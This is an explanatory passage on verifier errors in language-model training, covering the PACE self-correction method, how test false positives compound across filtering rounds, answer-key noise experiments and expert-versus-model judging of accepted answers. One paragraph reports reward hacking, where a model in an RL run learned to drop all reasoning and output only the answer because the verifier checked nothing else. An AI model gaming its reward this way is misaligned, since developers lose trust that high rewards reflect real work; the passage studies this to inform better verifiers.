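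Rao and colleagues propose PACE, a method for learning from failed problems without a teacher. PACE draws two solutions per problem from the model. If both are wrong, it shows the same model one of them with the right answer and asks the model to find the error and write a corrected solution. The model could invent steps that lead to the known answer, so PACE removes the final answer from the corrected solution and checks whether the model reaches it again from the reasoning alone. It then trains the model to prefer the corrected solution to the failed one.

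### Wrong answers in the training data

When a verifier wrongly accepts an output, the model is trained to imitate it. Suppose 10% of a model's programs are right, and the tests accept all the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 programs, the tests accept 100 right ones and 180 wrong ones, so 36% of the training data is right. The precision ceiling therefore also limits what the model learns from this data. A model that reproduces the data perfectly is right 36% of the time, which is still a large improvement on 10%.

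A second round of filtering starts with about 357 correct programs in every 1,000. If the tests again accept 20% of the wrong ones, they keep 357 correct programs and 129 wrong ones, so 74% of the remaining programs are correct. A third round would raise that share to 93%. Each round multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong programs by five.

This works only if the verifier makes independent errors in each round, but a fixed test suite repeats its errors. Every wrong program in the training data has already passed the tests, so exact copies will pass again. If the model produces only such copies, the tests accept everything in the second round, and the share of correct programs stays at 36% in every later round. Real models also write new programs, so actual results may fall between these extremes. Developers still need new tests or a different verifier to remove errors that the old tests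 missed.

A model trained with reinforcement learning can also learn to exploit whatever the verifier doesn't check. In one long training run by Du and colleagues, the average output on the training problems shrank from 205 tokens to nine, while rewards stayed high. The verifier checked only the final answer and its formatting, and the model had learned to give the answer without any reasoning. The damage was limited, since the model still wrote solutions of normal length to new problems.

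Errors are especially common in the training data for hard problems. Rao and colleagues grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before the verifier accepted an answer, then had human experts and two language models judge a sample of the accepted answers. The table shows the share that each judged wrong.

| Attempts needed | Human experts | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
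|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28.0% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35.0% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49.0% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

The experts judged roughly twice as many answers wrong as the DeepSeek model did, and roughly four times as many as the Qwen model did. If the experts were right, a developer who used either model to check training data would greatly underestimate how many answers were wrong.

As with program tests, when the first success comes late, the problem is usually hard for the model, and the precision ceiling is lower on hard problems. Curricula deliberately include problems with very rare successes, so some of the successes they train on will be false positives, which GRPO weights heavily because they are rare.

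Rao and colleagues also tested the effect of errors in the answer key by replacing 20% of the answers with "0" and training a Llama model on pairs of accepted and rejected solutions. With 16 draws per problem, the model produced a solution matching a false "0" in 28.1% of cases, compared with 4.3% with two draws. More draws gave the model more chances to reach the wrong answer that the verifier accepted.

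Even so, after four rounds of training, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was lower with two draws (12.7%) than with 16 (19.1%). Rao and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of useful training pairs. PACE reached 20.4%, with almost as few false matches as two draws.

With a correct answer key, the number of draws mattered much less. The Llama model scored 21.7% with two draws and 20.7% with 16, while a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 56.7% and 57.8%. PACE scored 22.2% with Llama and 57.5% with Qwen3, taking about a fifth as much processing time per problem as 16 draws.
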